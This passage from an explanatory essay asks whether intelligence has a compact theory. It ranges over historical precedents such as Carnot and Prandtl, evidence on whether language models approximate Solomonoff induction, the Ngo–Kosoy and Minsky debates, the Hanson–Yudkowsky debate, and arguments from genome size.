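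These replies show that a theory is possible, but not that it will be complete or simple. A good test would be to predict the exponents of scaling laws in advance, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. Even a complete learning mechanics would explain a method that engineers had already found. Deriving a program from a definition of intelligence is a different project, and even Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, don't see it as the main driver of modern AI. They think training on log loss may lead towards Solomonoff's ideal, but this would not mean the method came from the theory.

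### Steam engines, aeroplanes and electricity

In engineering, the machine has often come before the theory. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient such engines could be in 1824. In its modern form, Carnot's result is:

highest possible efficiency = 1 − cold temperature / hot temperature

An engine that takes in steam at 150°C and releases heat at 20°C can turn at most 31% of the heat into work. With steam at 300°C, the limit is 49%. The calculation uses temperatures measured from absolute zero. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2026) says that the lack of a theory of heat held steam engines back for decades, and that engineers later used the theory to identify which hardware problems were worth solving, such as handling high pressure.

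That account is slightly oversimplified, since engineers were building high-pressure engines about 20 years before Carnot explained their advantage. Rudolf Diesel's engine is a better example of what the theory made possible. In the 1890s Diesel tried to design an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. His original design proved impractical, and it took years of experiments to produce a working engine, which differed considerably from that design.

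The gap was shorter for aeroplanes. The Wright brothers found that published figures for lift were unreliable, tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and flew in 1903. In 1918, Ludwig Prandtl published a practical theory of wings, which let designers compare wings before building them. It showed, for example, that doubling a wing's span cuts the drag caused by lift to a quarter, if speed and lift stay the same. Simon and colleagues add that aerodynamics helped people better understand how birds fly. That supports Marr's point about feathers, but people didn't need the full theory to build a flying machine.

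In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) compare AI today to electricity between Alessandro Volta's invention of the battery in 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in 1864. They propose two principles. The first is that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into small steps with few inputs each, which would explain why networks with many layers suit such functions. The second, which they call more conjectural, is that real learning problems give simple training methods a clear enough signal to follow.

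Electricity is the most encouraging of these precedents for the theory-first approach. Engineers built telegraphs and electric motors before Maxwell's theory, but nobody had tried to build a radio. The theory predicted electromagnetic waves, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the late 1880s, and radio followed. A theory of intelligence could likewise lead to machines that nobody would find by improving existing ones, though no current theory has done so.

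A more modest theory would still be useful. Kelly asks whether today's language models achieve 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on their chips. Carnot's formula gives the equivalent limit for a heat engine. AIXI can't give one for language models, because its definition ignores how much computation is needed, and scaling laws predict only how much a known design will improve with more resources.

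## Do large language models approximate the ideal predictor?

Some researchers think that Solomonoff induction applies to language models even though nobody derived the models from it, much as Carnot's formula applies to every heat engine, including those built by people who had never heard of it. Training on log loss might move the models towards Solomonoff induction.

### From two coins to all programs

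Suppose a network trains on sequences of coin flips. Half of the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and the other half come from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Nobody tells the network which coin produced which sequence.

Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 start with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the other. The next throw is also heads in 320 of the 400 and in 20 of the 100. Heads therefore follows heads in 340 of the 500, or 68%. Log loss is lowest when predictions match the real frequencies, so the best prediction is a 68% chance of heads.

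Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the odds are 4 to 1 that the first coin is being thrown, so the probability that the next throw is heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That probability rises to 76% after two heads and 79.9% after five. The network's predictions adapt to the coin while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning.

The same counting works for any number of sources. If the sources are all programs, and each program of l bits supplies a share 2^−l of the data, then the mixture with the lowest log loss is Solomonoff induction. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review a series of papers on this argument, most of them their own, in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. The argument assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it. No real network can represent the mixture over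 all programs, because it isn't computable, so the open question is how close a network can get.

### Networks trained on random programs

When the sources are simple enough for researchers to calculate the exact mixture, trained networks match it closely. In early work on coins with different biases, networks made the same predictions as the exact method, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails. In later experiments with coins whose bias changed without warning, the networks' total loss over 256 throws differed from the exact method's by about 0.01 bits. The networks also learned the prior in their training data. A network trained on one pattern of changes did worse when the changes followed another pattern, as did the exact method designed for the first pattern.

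In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs instead of coin flips. They ran random bits as programs on a universal machine, limiting the programs' length and running time. Most random programs print something uninteresting, but the researchers proved that they could sample programs in almost any way, as long as every program had some chance of being chosen. A simple sampling method that imitated the structure of real programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Training on the output then helped networks compress data from other tasks, such as modular arithmetic and reversing a string.

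Every choice of sampling method amounts to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some universal machine, but useful patterns may have very long programs on that machine, so the freedom to choose the method helps less than it seems to. Nobody can calculate the exact answer for all programs, so good results on other tasks are only indirect evidence that a network is close to that answer.

Models can also stop matching the exact method outside their training conditions. Some transformers matched context-tree weighting, the method behind the Pac-Man agent, on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they were trained on. They failed badly at 1,024 symbols, although context-tree weighting works at any length.

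### A text model that compresses pictures

Any predictor can also compress files. A technique called arithmetic coding uses about as many bits for each symbol as the predictor's log loss on that symbol, so a symbol predicted with probability 15/16 takes only 0.09 bits. A receiver with the same predictor can reconstruct the file exactly.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used this to test models on kinds of data they had never trained on. The table shows the compressed size of one gigabyte of each kind of data, as a percentage of the original. Both networks had trained only on text.

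| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (made for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (made for sound) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

The small network more than doubled the size of the images, while Chinchilla outperformed compressors designed for images and sound. Chinchilla must have learned ways of finding patterns that aren't specific to language. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ordinary compressors, because every method was limited to chunks of 2,048 bytes and gzip compresses better when it can use more of the preceding data.

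The main caveat is in the last row of the table. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, so using the model instead of gzip saves space only when there are more than about 350 gigabytes of text to compress. A predictor's size is hard to ignore because Solomonoff's theory gives long hypotheses a low weight.

The parameters don't always need to be counted, though, because the receiver doesn't always need a copy of them. NNCP, a neural compressor, starts untrained and learns from the file as it compresses it, so the receiver can train an identical network on the part it has already decoded. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), variants of NNCP and of CMIX, which combines many small networks, hold the top two places on a large text-compression benchmark. A variant of CMIX also leads the Hutter Prize, which Hutter set up to reward compression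 of a gigabyte of Wikipedia. The prize counts the decompressor as part of the compressed size.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) looked for a size at which pre-trained networks beat standard compressors even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. Networks with up to about 20 million parameters could do this on a gigabyte of data, but they generally did poorly on kinds of data that were missing from their training. The broad ability that Chinchilla showed must appear somewhere between 20 million parameters and the billions, and nobody has established where or why.

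### A small gap can hide a large failure

Li and Teng proved that a network can come very close to the mixture on average and still fail badly on a rare task. Suppose a network's total log loss is on average 0.1 bits worse than the mixture's, and one task has a prior weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million. The mixture's total squared error on that task is of order 20, but the network's can be higher by an amount of order 0.1/2^−20, or roughly 100,000. The extra squared error is still only of order 0.1 when averaged over all tasks by their prior weights.

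Developers can address this by giving important rare tasks a larger share of the training data. If they raise the one-in-a-million task's share to 1% and the model still gets within 0.1 bits of the new mixture, the limit on total error for that task falls to about 20. For the same reason, developers who fine-tune a model on new material have reason to mix in some of the old, so that the old tasks keep a reasonable share.

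Real gaps are much larger than 0.1 bits. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a model with one billion parameters has a loss about half a bit per token higher than a model with ten billion. Over 1,000 tokens, the smaller model must be at least 500 bits behind the ideal. A gap that large makes the limits too loose to guarantee much, even for fairly common tasks. Li and Teng's results help explain why a model can combine high benchmark scores with strange failures, but they give no reason to think that frontier models are close to the ideal.

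### Common patterns and short programs

A network minimizes log loss by matching the frequencies in its training data, whether or not the common patterns have short programs. For example, a very short program that alternates 0 and 1 outputs 010101 and then a 0. But if 90% of the training sequences that begin with 010101 continue with a 1, the network with the lowest log loss will predict a 1 with probability 90%.

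*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) bases its case on the claim that log loss does not itself favour short programs. The paper accepts that a network could learn to favour them, but the preference would have to come from the data, the network's design or the training method. Spending more computation on the same objective only brings the network closer to the same target.

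This is right, but it narrows Genewein and colleagues' claim more than it refutes it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, the preference for short programs came from the random programs. For a language model, it would have to come from internet text. Genewein and colleagues think that a huge and varied collection of writing, code and mathematics is a heavily biased but roughly universal sample of programs' output, though they concede that human text doesn't cover the output of all programs and that nobody knows how to define the separate "tasks" in it. Their view seems plausible for the kinds of pattern people write about.

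Ordinary Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, so it may be the wrong ideal for a trained model. Nathan Young points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that joining all the training documents into one long sequence makes the predictor also look for patterns in their order, such as alphabetical sorting. Young's alternative starts with some weight on every universal machine, then shifts the weight towards machines that make the training documents likely. This describes training better and shows how much of the resulting prior comes from the data.

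Zenil and colleagues also consider compression a weak test. Ordinary compressors exploit repeated passages and common symbols, and a network can beat them by exploiting the same regularities more thoroughly. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but they have no such regularities. A stronger test would compare sequences that look equally irregular but come from programs of different lengths.

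Their own experiments are less persuasive than the argument. In one, they listed 11,250 simple rules for generating bits, such as repeating a pattern or combining earlier bits, and picked 48 as targets. Each predictor saw 16 bits and had to predict the next 64:

- A small transformer, trained only on those 16 bits, got 54% right.
- A predictor that averaged over the listed rules that fitted the data, with more weight on rules with shorter descriptions, got 65%.
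- A predictor that weighted all the fitting rules equally got 75%.

Unlike the transformer, the two averaging predictors had a list that contained the right answer. Zenil and colleagues say that the transformer isn't meant to represent a frontier model, and results from a network given only 16 bits reveal little about one trained on trillions of words. Equal weights also worked better than Solomonoff-style weights, so the advantage came from having the right hypotheses, and the preference for short ones reduced it.

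Another experiment did use language models. Zenil and colleagues compared 26 versions, ranging from 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, against a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one tenth can never fall more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, every model was further behind than that on its worst sequence. The best trailed the code by 4.5 bits and the median by 36.5. Over 256 digits, the gap settled at between about 7 and 13 bits for the three best models, as it would for a mixture with a smaller weight on the code, but it kept growing for three others.

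That is reasonable evidence that many smaller models aren't well-behaved mixtures on this kind of data. It's hard to conclude more, because the researchers ignored any probability a model gave to tokens other than the three permitted digits, and for one model this was up to 83% of the total. Putting a space after each digit changed some of the findings, including an apparent improvement with model size.

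### Where a preference for simplicity could come from

Training data can't fully explain why networks do well on new inputs. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that a network could fit all its training data and still produce any output on other inputs, even if the data came from random programs. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore look for a bias toward simplicity in untrained networks.

A toy example shows how one could arise. Suppose a machine has ten on-off switches. One rule needs only three of them in exact positions, so all 2^7, or 128, settings of the other seven produce it. A second rule needs all ten in exact positions, so only one setting produces it. If both rules fit the data, somebody who tries settings at random until one fits is 128 times as likely to find the first rule as the second. The same arithmetic gives short programs more weight in Solomonoff induction.

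Similarly, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for wide networks of a simple type, a disproportionate share of the possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Arthur Jacot (2026) found another possible mechanism. For one common type of network, under certain assumptions, a measure of the parameters' magnitude is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training keeps that measure small.

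Ebtekar and colleagues treat this evidence as preliminary. A small circuit also isn't quite the same as a short program, because a program of a few lines can repeat a step a million times, while a circuit needs separate parts for every repetition. Models that write out their reasoning come closer to running programs, because they reuse the same network for every token.

Other findings count against the resemblance. If the order of some observations carries no information, a Bayesian's predictions shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction as more of those observations arrive. Fabian Falck and colleagues found such systematic drift in leading language models. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) identifies conditions under which a transformer's attention step calculates a Bayesian average, but an average can discard information needed for the prediction.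 For example, two equally likely sources with values −1 and 1 have the same average as two with values 0 and 0, although the two cases call for different predictions.

None of this settles the question for frontier models. After the first stage of training, developers train them with rewards, so the finished model is no longer the one with the lowest log loss on text. Zenil and colleagues exempt two frontier systems, Fable and Astra, from their verdict on the grounds that they also build explicit models such as programs. It seems fair to think of the first stage as producing a rough Bayesian mixture of the patterns in human text. There is much less evidence that the weights in this mixture resemble Solomonoff's. Genewein and colleagues, who favour the comparison, accept that the gap is still large.

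### From prediction to action

AIXI needs a planner as well as a predictor, but theorists have shown that prediction can replace much of the planning. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions as well as the world's responses. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it will. It chooses the action with the highest estimate.

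Suppose the agent is at the bottom of a slide with two moves left. Resting gives a reward of 1 per move. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down afterwards gives 5. At first the agent predicts that at the top it would slide half the time and rest half the time. It therefore values climbing at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, which is more than the 2 it would get from resting twice. It climbs, then slides because sliding now gives the most reward. After this it predicts that it will slide next time too, so its estimate for climbing rises towards 5. In this way it learns the value of a two-step plan while looking only one step ahead. Catt and colleagues proved that, in any computable environment, the expected difference between the value of Self-AIXI's behaviour and the best achievable under its beliefs shrinks to zero. Kim and Lee's 2026 agent goes further and predicts total future reward directly,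 without a model of the world.

Neither agent can be computed in its ideal form, but chess provides a practical test of the same idea. Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess program Stockfish would evaluate positions from 10 million games. Without searching future moves, the transformer solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2,299 in a tournament among programs. Its training still depended on planning, however, because Stockfish had searched ahead to produce the evaluations.

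Search during play still improved results a lot. In the same tournament, the program Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2,418 using its network's evaluations alone, and 2,858 when it also ran 400 simulations per move. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 440 points above an opponent is expected to score about 93%.

Imitating good decisions also raises a problem that more accurate prediction doesn't solve. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that door. If the model now picks the left door at random and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left, when the real chance is one half. Researchers call this a causal delusion. An agent can avoid it by treating its own actions as choices, not as evidence, and learning only from how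 the world responds. Pedro Ortega has worked out a version of Solomonoff induction that does this, but nobody has tested it in practice.

Language models have had related trouble. In one benchmark, the leading models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but didn't play it well, and more examples of expert play often failed to help. Genewein and colleagues still called such performance brittle in early 2026. That description of what models can do is already out of date. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. Training with rewards probably helps, because the model learns from the results of its own actions.

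A good predictor can also make search much faster. Levin search takes about 2^100 attempts to reach a particular 100-bit program. If a trained model assigns the right program a probability of one in a thousand, sampling from the model finds it in about a thousand attempts. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* treats this as the link between learning and search, because the time needed to solve a task depends on the probability the model assigns to the solution.

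Those thousand attempts are useful only if something can recognise the right one, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests or the rules of a game. Zenil and colleagues used their simple rules again to show how much an outside check can matter. A program started with eight bits and added one each round. When it added its own predictions as if they were true, its final accuracy on the real sequence was 54%, although it never contradicted any bit it had accepted. When it was given one true bit at a random position each round, accuracy reached 99%. When it chose the position where its leading hypotheses differed most and was given the true bit there, it identified all 48 rules, in about five rounds on average.

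## Does intelligence have one compact theory, or is it many separate skills?

Even if language models did approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, a short formula for prediction might explain very little about what makes a mind capable, because a mind could be a large collection of skills that have little in common. Marr wanted researchers to work out what a system computes before studying its parts, but he also warned that some abilities may have no simple theory.

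### Problems without a clean theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished two kinds of problem. Some problems have a clean theory, which states what has to be computed and why, regardless of the method. The Fourier transform, for example, has the same definition whether a computer calculates it step by step or an arrangement of lenses does it all at once. Other problems can be solved only by many processes acting together, and the simplest description of the solution is the whole set of processes and their interactions.

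Marr's main candidate for a problem without a clean theory was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Only a few of the forces along the chain determine how it folds at each moment, and these may change from one moment to the next. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it fails if most of them are crucial at some stage. In 1977 the most promising approach was to simulate the chain in detail, by brute force, until it settled.

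Marr suspected that parts of vision have no single compact theory. Bela Julesz had proposed an elegant rule that people's ability to see a difference between two textures depends only on how often each brightness occurs and how often pairs of brightnesses occur at a given spacing. But he then found textures that differ in these statistics and still look the same. Marr's own explanation used a collection of rather messy grouping processes, some of which favour vertical or horizontal arrangements for no obvious reason. Evolution added abilities such as seeing colour, motion and depth as they became useful, so Marr saw no reason why one theory should cover them all. Even English grammar might be a set of useful conventions with no deep principle behind it.

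The distinction is hard to apply because failing to find a clean theory doesn't prove that none exists. A big, clumsy program that works may even contain one, obscured by its details. Marr thought of the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, and reported that many people in the field expected that at least one important principle about organising knowledge, and probably several, would be central to intelligence.

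A clean theory also has to do more than state the goal. Success at chess can be defined as taking the opponent's king, and exhaustive search could in principle achieve it, but Marr didn't think this captured the real problem of playing chess. AIXI seems open to the same objection, because it defines its goal exactly and then relies on exhaustive search.

### A network that predicts folding

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. It had about 93 million parameters and had trained on roughly 170,000 known structures. It also compared each protein with related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably near each other.

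Biochemists already had a short statement of what folding computes, at least for small proteins. Roughly, the chain settles into the shape with the lowest energy. Although correct, this statement was nearly useless as a method for finding that shape, because even if each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes to compare.

AlphaFold fits Marr's guess about protein folding fairly well, since the method that finally worked relies on a large number of learned parameters. This doesn't prove that a short theory is impossible. AlphaFold also isn't a theory of how folding happens, because it predicts the protein's final shape but not the route the chain takes to reach it.

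Marr expected researchers to work out the processes in a messy problem one by one. AlphaFold's designers built in some knowledge of geometry and evolution, but AlphaFold learned most of the details in training. An ability can therefore lack a clean theory even if the procedure that learns it has one. For general intelligence, looking for a compact theory of learning is more promising than looking for one of the skills that learning produces.

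### Momentum or fitness?

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or more like biological fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, for carts and planets alike, and the total stays the same in a collision. If a 2 kg cart moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg cart and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second.

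Fitness is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants. No formula calculates it from a few basic traits. A gene that protects bacteria against an antibiotic helps them in a patient who is taking the drug, but it may slow their growth elsewhere. To work out an organism's fitness, a biologist would need to describe more or less the whole organism and its environment.

Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that intelligence, like momentum, has a compact mathematical theory, and was sceptical of it. Human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the closest thing to it that people have built. Ngo conceded that humans can do many tasks that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests a general principle. But an animal can also thrive in a new habitat, and that doesn't make evolutionary fitness any easier to formalise.

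Ngo didn't count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason that physics isn't a simple and powerful description of biology. Physics covers every atom in a bird, but nobody can use its equations to work out why the bird migrates. AIXI similarly covers every possible environment by brute force, without explaining how a mind with limited time should think. Marr made a similar point about chess. Part of the dispute is therefore about what a theory has to explain, since nobody denies that AIXI's formula is short.

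Vanessa Kosoy defended the search for a theory of intelligence by comparing the human brain to Africa. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory could explain which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely. Kosoy argued that the human brain is likewise one arbitrary example of a mind. A theory of intelligence should describe the whole range of possible minds, so the messiness of one is weak evidence that no such theory exists.

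Kosoy also argued that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics, because people discover physical laws by forming beliefs from evidence. If we expect the basic laws of physics to be simple, we should expect the rules for forming beliefs to be simple too.

Ngo answered that a tool for understanding something can be more complicated than the thing itself. People can use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, for example, even though mathematics is far more complex than the game. That seems right, because the order in which people come to know things reveals little about how long a description each one needs. Ngo also accepted that fitness has a short definition, and that someone could define intelligence just as briefly, as performance across many tasks. But such a definition, like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, specifies how to measure intelligence without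 explaining how it works.

Another critic compared minds to methods for multiplying tables of numbers. The usual method needs 8 multiplications to combine two 2-by-2 tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a less obvious method that needs only 7. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies two 1,024-by-1,024 tables with about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Methods that do even better on very large tables are much more complicated. If intelligence is like this, better programs will tend to be longer and harder to understand.

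Kosoy replied that a theory could still describe how performance depends on a program's length and running time. Legg's proof that powerful predictors can't be simple is a small part of such a theory. A complete theory might be compact and true without identifying which program to write.

### Is the contrast badly drawn?

Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of rational agency, thought that Ngo had chosen the wrong contrast. Intelligence may well be as messy as fitness, but fitness is part of a very successful theory. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness from its traits, yet they can prove general results about natural selection. For example, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

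relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors giving up one expected offspring if it lets a full sibling have more than two extra, because full siblings have a relatedness of one half. The rule applies to both ants and squirrels. On this view, researchers should look for a theory of intelligence equivalent to the theory of evolution, and whether intelligence resembles momentum doesn't matter much.

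Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could build much on such a theory. Programmers can write "x + y" without thinking about transistors, and build many layers of software on top, because addition works essentially every time. Rough theories support fewer layers. If each layer behaves as predicted 99% of the time, and failures are independent, 100 layers all behave as predicted only 37% of the time. A theory of intelligence as imprecise as much of biology could explain a lot about minds and still be a poor basis for deriving one.

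In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as one about extreme cases. Imagining an animal with unlimited offspring doesn't teach biologists much about real animals. Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" is a similar fiction, and that researchers would learn more by studying how limited minds work. AIXI's supporters can reply that limiting cases sometimes help a lot, as Carnot's ideal engine did by setting a benchmark for real engines, though AIXI sets no such benchmark for real machines.

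### A mind made of many agents

Marvin Minsky, who helped propose the Dartmouth summer study, rejected the idea of a single principle in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, writing that the power of intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". He described the mind as a large number of small agents, none of them intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent picks a place to start, another adds blocks, and a third decides when the tower is high enough. Adding a block takes further agents for finding, grasping and moving it, and none of the agents understands what a tower is.

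Late in life, however, Minsky called algorithmic probability, the idea behind Solomonoff induction, the most important discovery since Gödel's. He urged people to spend their lives looking for practical approximations to it. The two opinions are compatible, because the best possible prediction can have a short definition even if every mind that predicts well is made of many different parts.

Ngo has since moved towards a mathematical version of Minsky's view. In 2025, Ngo sketched a theory in which agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and those consist of still smaller ones. The theory is meant to apply to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. So Ngo, though sceptical of realism, is also looking for a unified mathematical framework, but one that doesn't start from a perfect reasoner.

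Ngo's main complaint about the standard theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility, is about how it handles merging agents. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to divide, each cares only about how many they get, and they build a joint agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice all the cakes scores 6, an even split scores 5, and giving Bob all of them scores 4, so Alice gets everything. Only equal weights avoid this, but then the joint agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could sway it.

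People solve this problem with procedures such as "I cut, you choose", which give neither side a reason to cheat. Ngo proposes that minds do something similar. Their parts might settle predictions by betting against one another, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value.

One critic replied that the cake example is unfair to the standard theory. If Alice values each extra cake equally, she should accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes. Ngo agreed, but said that such deals reward lying during the bargaining and give the loser a reason to back out. Ngo sees these problems, which count as details in the standard theory, as signs that the theory has left out something important.

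The proposal is far from a finished theory, and Ngo says it needs much more mathematics. The research projects he supervises mostly aim at a multi-agent understanding of intelligence, including how agents threaten one another, merge and model each other's thinking. Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter to extend AIXI to other goals, has come to doubt that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, but he isn't convinced by Ngo's alternative either. Ngo expects the two approaches to agree in the limit of extremely good planning, which would require an agent to plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. Ngo considers that well beyond superintelligence.

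*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) also argues that intelligence is social and plural. It cites findings that advanced models internally simulate interactions between several agents, and that this makes their reasoning more accurate. These findings probably fit Minsky's picture of a mind with many parts. But the agents appeared during training, whereas his picture might suggest that programmers would write them one at a time. A mind with many parts can therefore still come from one fairly simple learning procedure.

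### A few insights or a mass of knowledge?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a practical version of the same question in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights, a small project that found them could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. If it depends on many modest tools and facts, progress should be more gradual and shared among many groups.

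*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became extraordinarily productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

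Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve its own thinking would be different, because each improvement could make the next one easier to find. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from a superhuman one. He had also earlier called intelligence the product of "a complex set of principles", so neither side was defending a theory as compact as AIXI.

Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had written Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb. Eurisko made some promising discoveries but then made little further progress. Lenat concluded that such programs learn slowly mainly because they know too little.

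Cyc was meant to fix this. Suppose someone searches for a picture of a happy person, and one photograph has the caption "A man watches his daughter take her first steps". The caption doesn't mention happiness, but a program can find the picture if it has rules that first steps are an achievement, that parents love their children, and that people are happy when those they love achieve something. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the project had taken about 100 person-years since 1984 and had produced about a million hand-written rules and facts, or about 40 per person per working day.

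Yudkowsky gave Cyc almost no chance, and proposed testing it by replacing every English word in the database with a random label and seeing how much the program still knew. Yudkowsky argued that a "cat" label linked only to other labels isn't knowledge of cats. One reader objected that enough links might determine what the labels mean, much as a long enough coded message has only one sensible decoding. Language models now give that objection some support, because the tokens they train on are arbitrary numbers and they have learned a great deal from how those numbers occur together.

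On the main disagreements, the record is mixed:

| Topic | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-entered facts | Cyc was promising | Cyc was hopeless | General learning methods left Cyc far behind |
| Computing power | A major source of progress | Much less important than algorithms | Leading models needed enormous amounts |
| Sharing between projects | Would get easier as designs converged | Would be hard | Researchers reuse similar networks for text, images and speech |
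| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | A good enough design could skip much of it | Go didn't need it, but language models did |

Hanson was clearly wrong to expect that machines able to use Cyc's tidy database would be feasible well before machines able to use ordinary human writing. Engineers instead trained networks directly on books and web pages, and built the strongest systems without Cyc.

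Yudkowsky was just as wrong about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. That may be possible with a program nobody has found, but AI did not progress that way.

The importance of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for the view that a good design can discard centuries of human expertise. But Go has exact rules, so a program can generate unlimited practice games for itself. The networks with the broadest abilities first trained on a large share of what people have written. Hanson's "content" turned out to matter a lot, though the networks learned it from text instead of having people enter it fact by fact.

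Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on generality. He later argued that people can design cars even though they have no special brain region for it. One type of network now handles many skills that once needed separate programs, which counts against the idea that every skill requires its own machinery. But no small team derived that type of network from a theory of intelligence. The transformer was one important insight, and much of the remaining progress came from a long series of small improvements and vast amounts of data and computing power.

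### How much can a genome specify?

The size of the human genome is another argument for a compact theory. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Recording a single bit about each would take about 16,000 genomes, so the genome can't list every connection. It must contain rules for growing a brain that can learn, and those rules must be far shorter than a description of the finished brain.

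That conclusion is sound, but a "far shorter" description could still be long. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes, and that about half of this concerns the brain. Those 25 megabytes would fill more than 8,000 pages of ordinary text. This is an upper limit, and the part that specifies learning could be much smaller. But 8,000 pages could describe hundreds of separate mechanisms, so the genome's size can't show that intelligence has a one-page theory.

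Experiments on ferrets are better evidence for a general learning procedure. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use these signals to see. Other evidence points to specialised machinery, such as a foal's ability to stand and walk within hours of birth, before it has had much time to learn.

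The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's estimate because a genome isn't a complete program for a brain. Its effects depend on how proteins fold, how cells signal to one another and what surrounds them. A living cell supplies the chemistry that folds the proteins, so the genome doesn't have to specify it. An engineer who wants to run the same "program" on a computer has to simulate all that chemistry or find a substitute for it. The basic laws of chemistry may be short, but simulating a growing brain with them would take an impossible amount of computation. The choice of reference machine raises the same problem for Solomonoff induction, since a description is short only relative to the machine that runs it.

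Experience also adds information. The eyes send the brain roughly 10 million bits a second. Over 20 years of waking life, that is about 4 × 10^15 bits, or nearly 700,000 times the capacity of the genome. Most of this is repetitive, but the rest could easily hold everything an adult knows. This supports a division between a compact learner and a huge body of learned skills. The amount learned doesn't count against a compact learner, because what a brain learns from experience need not be part of the procedure it started with.

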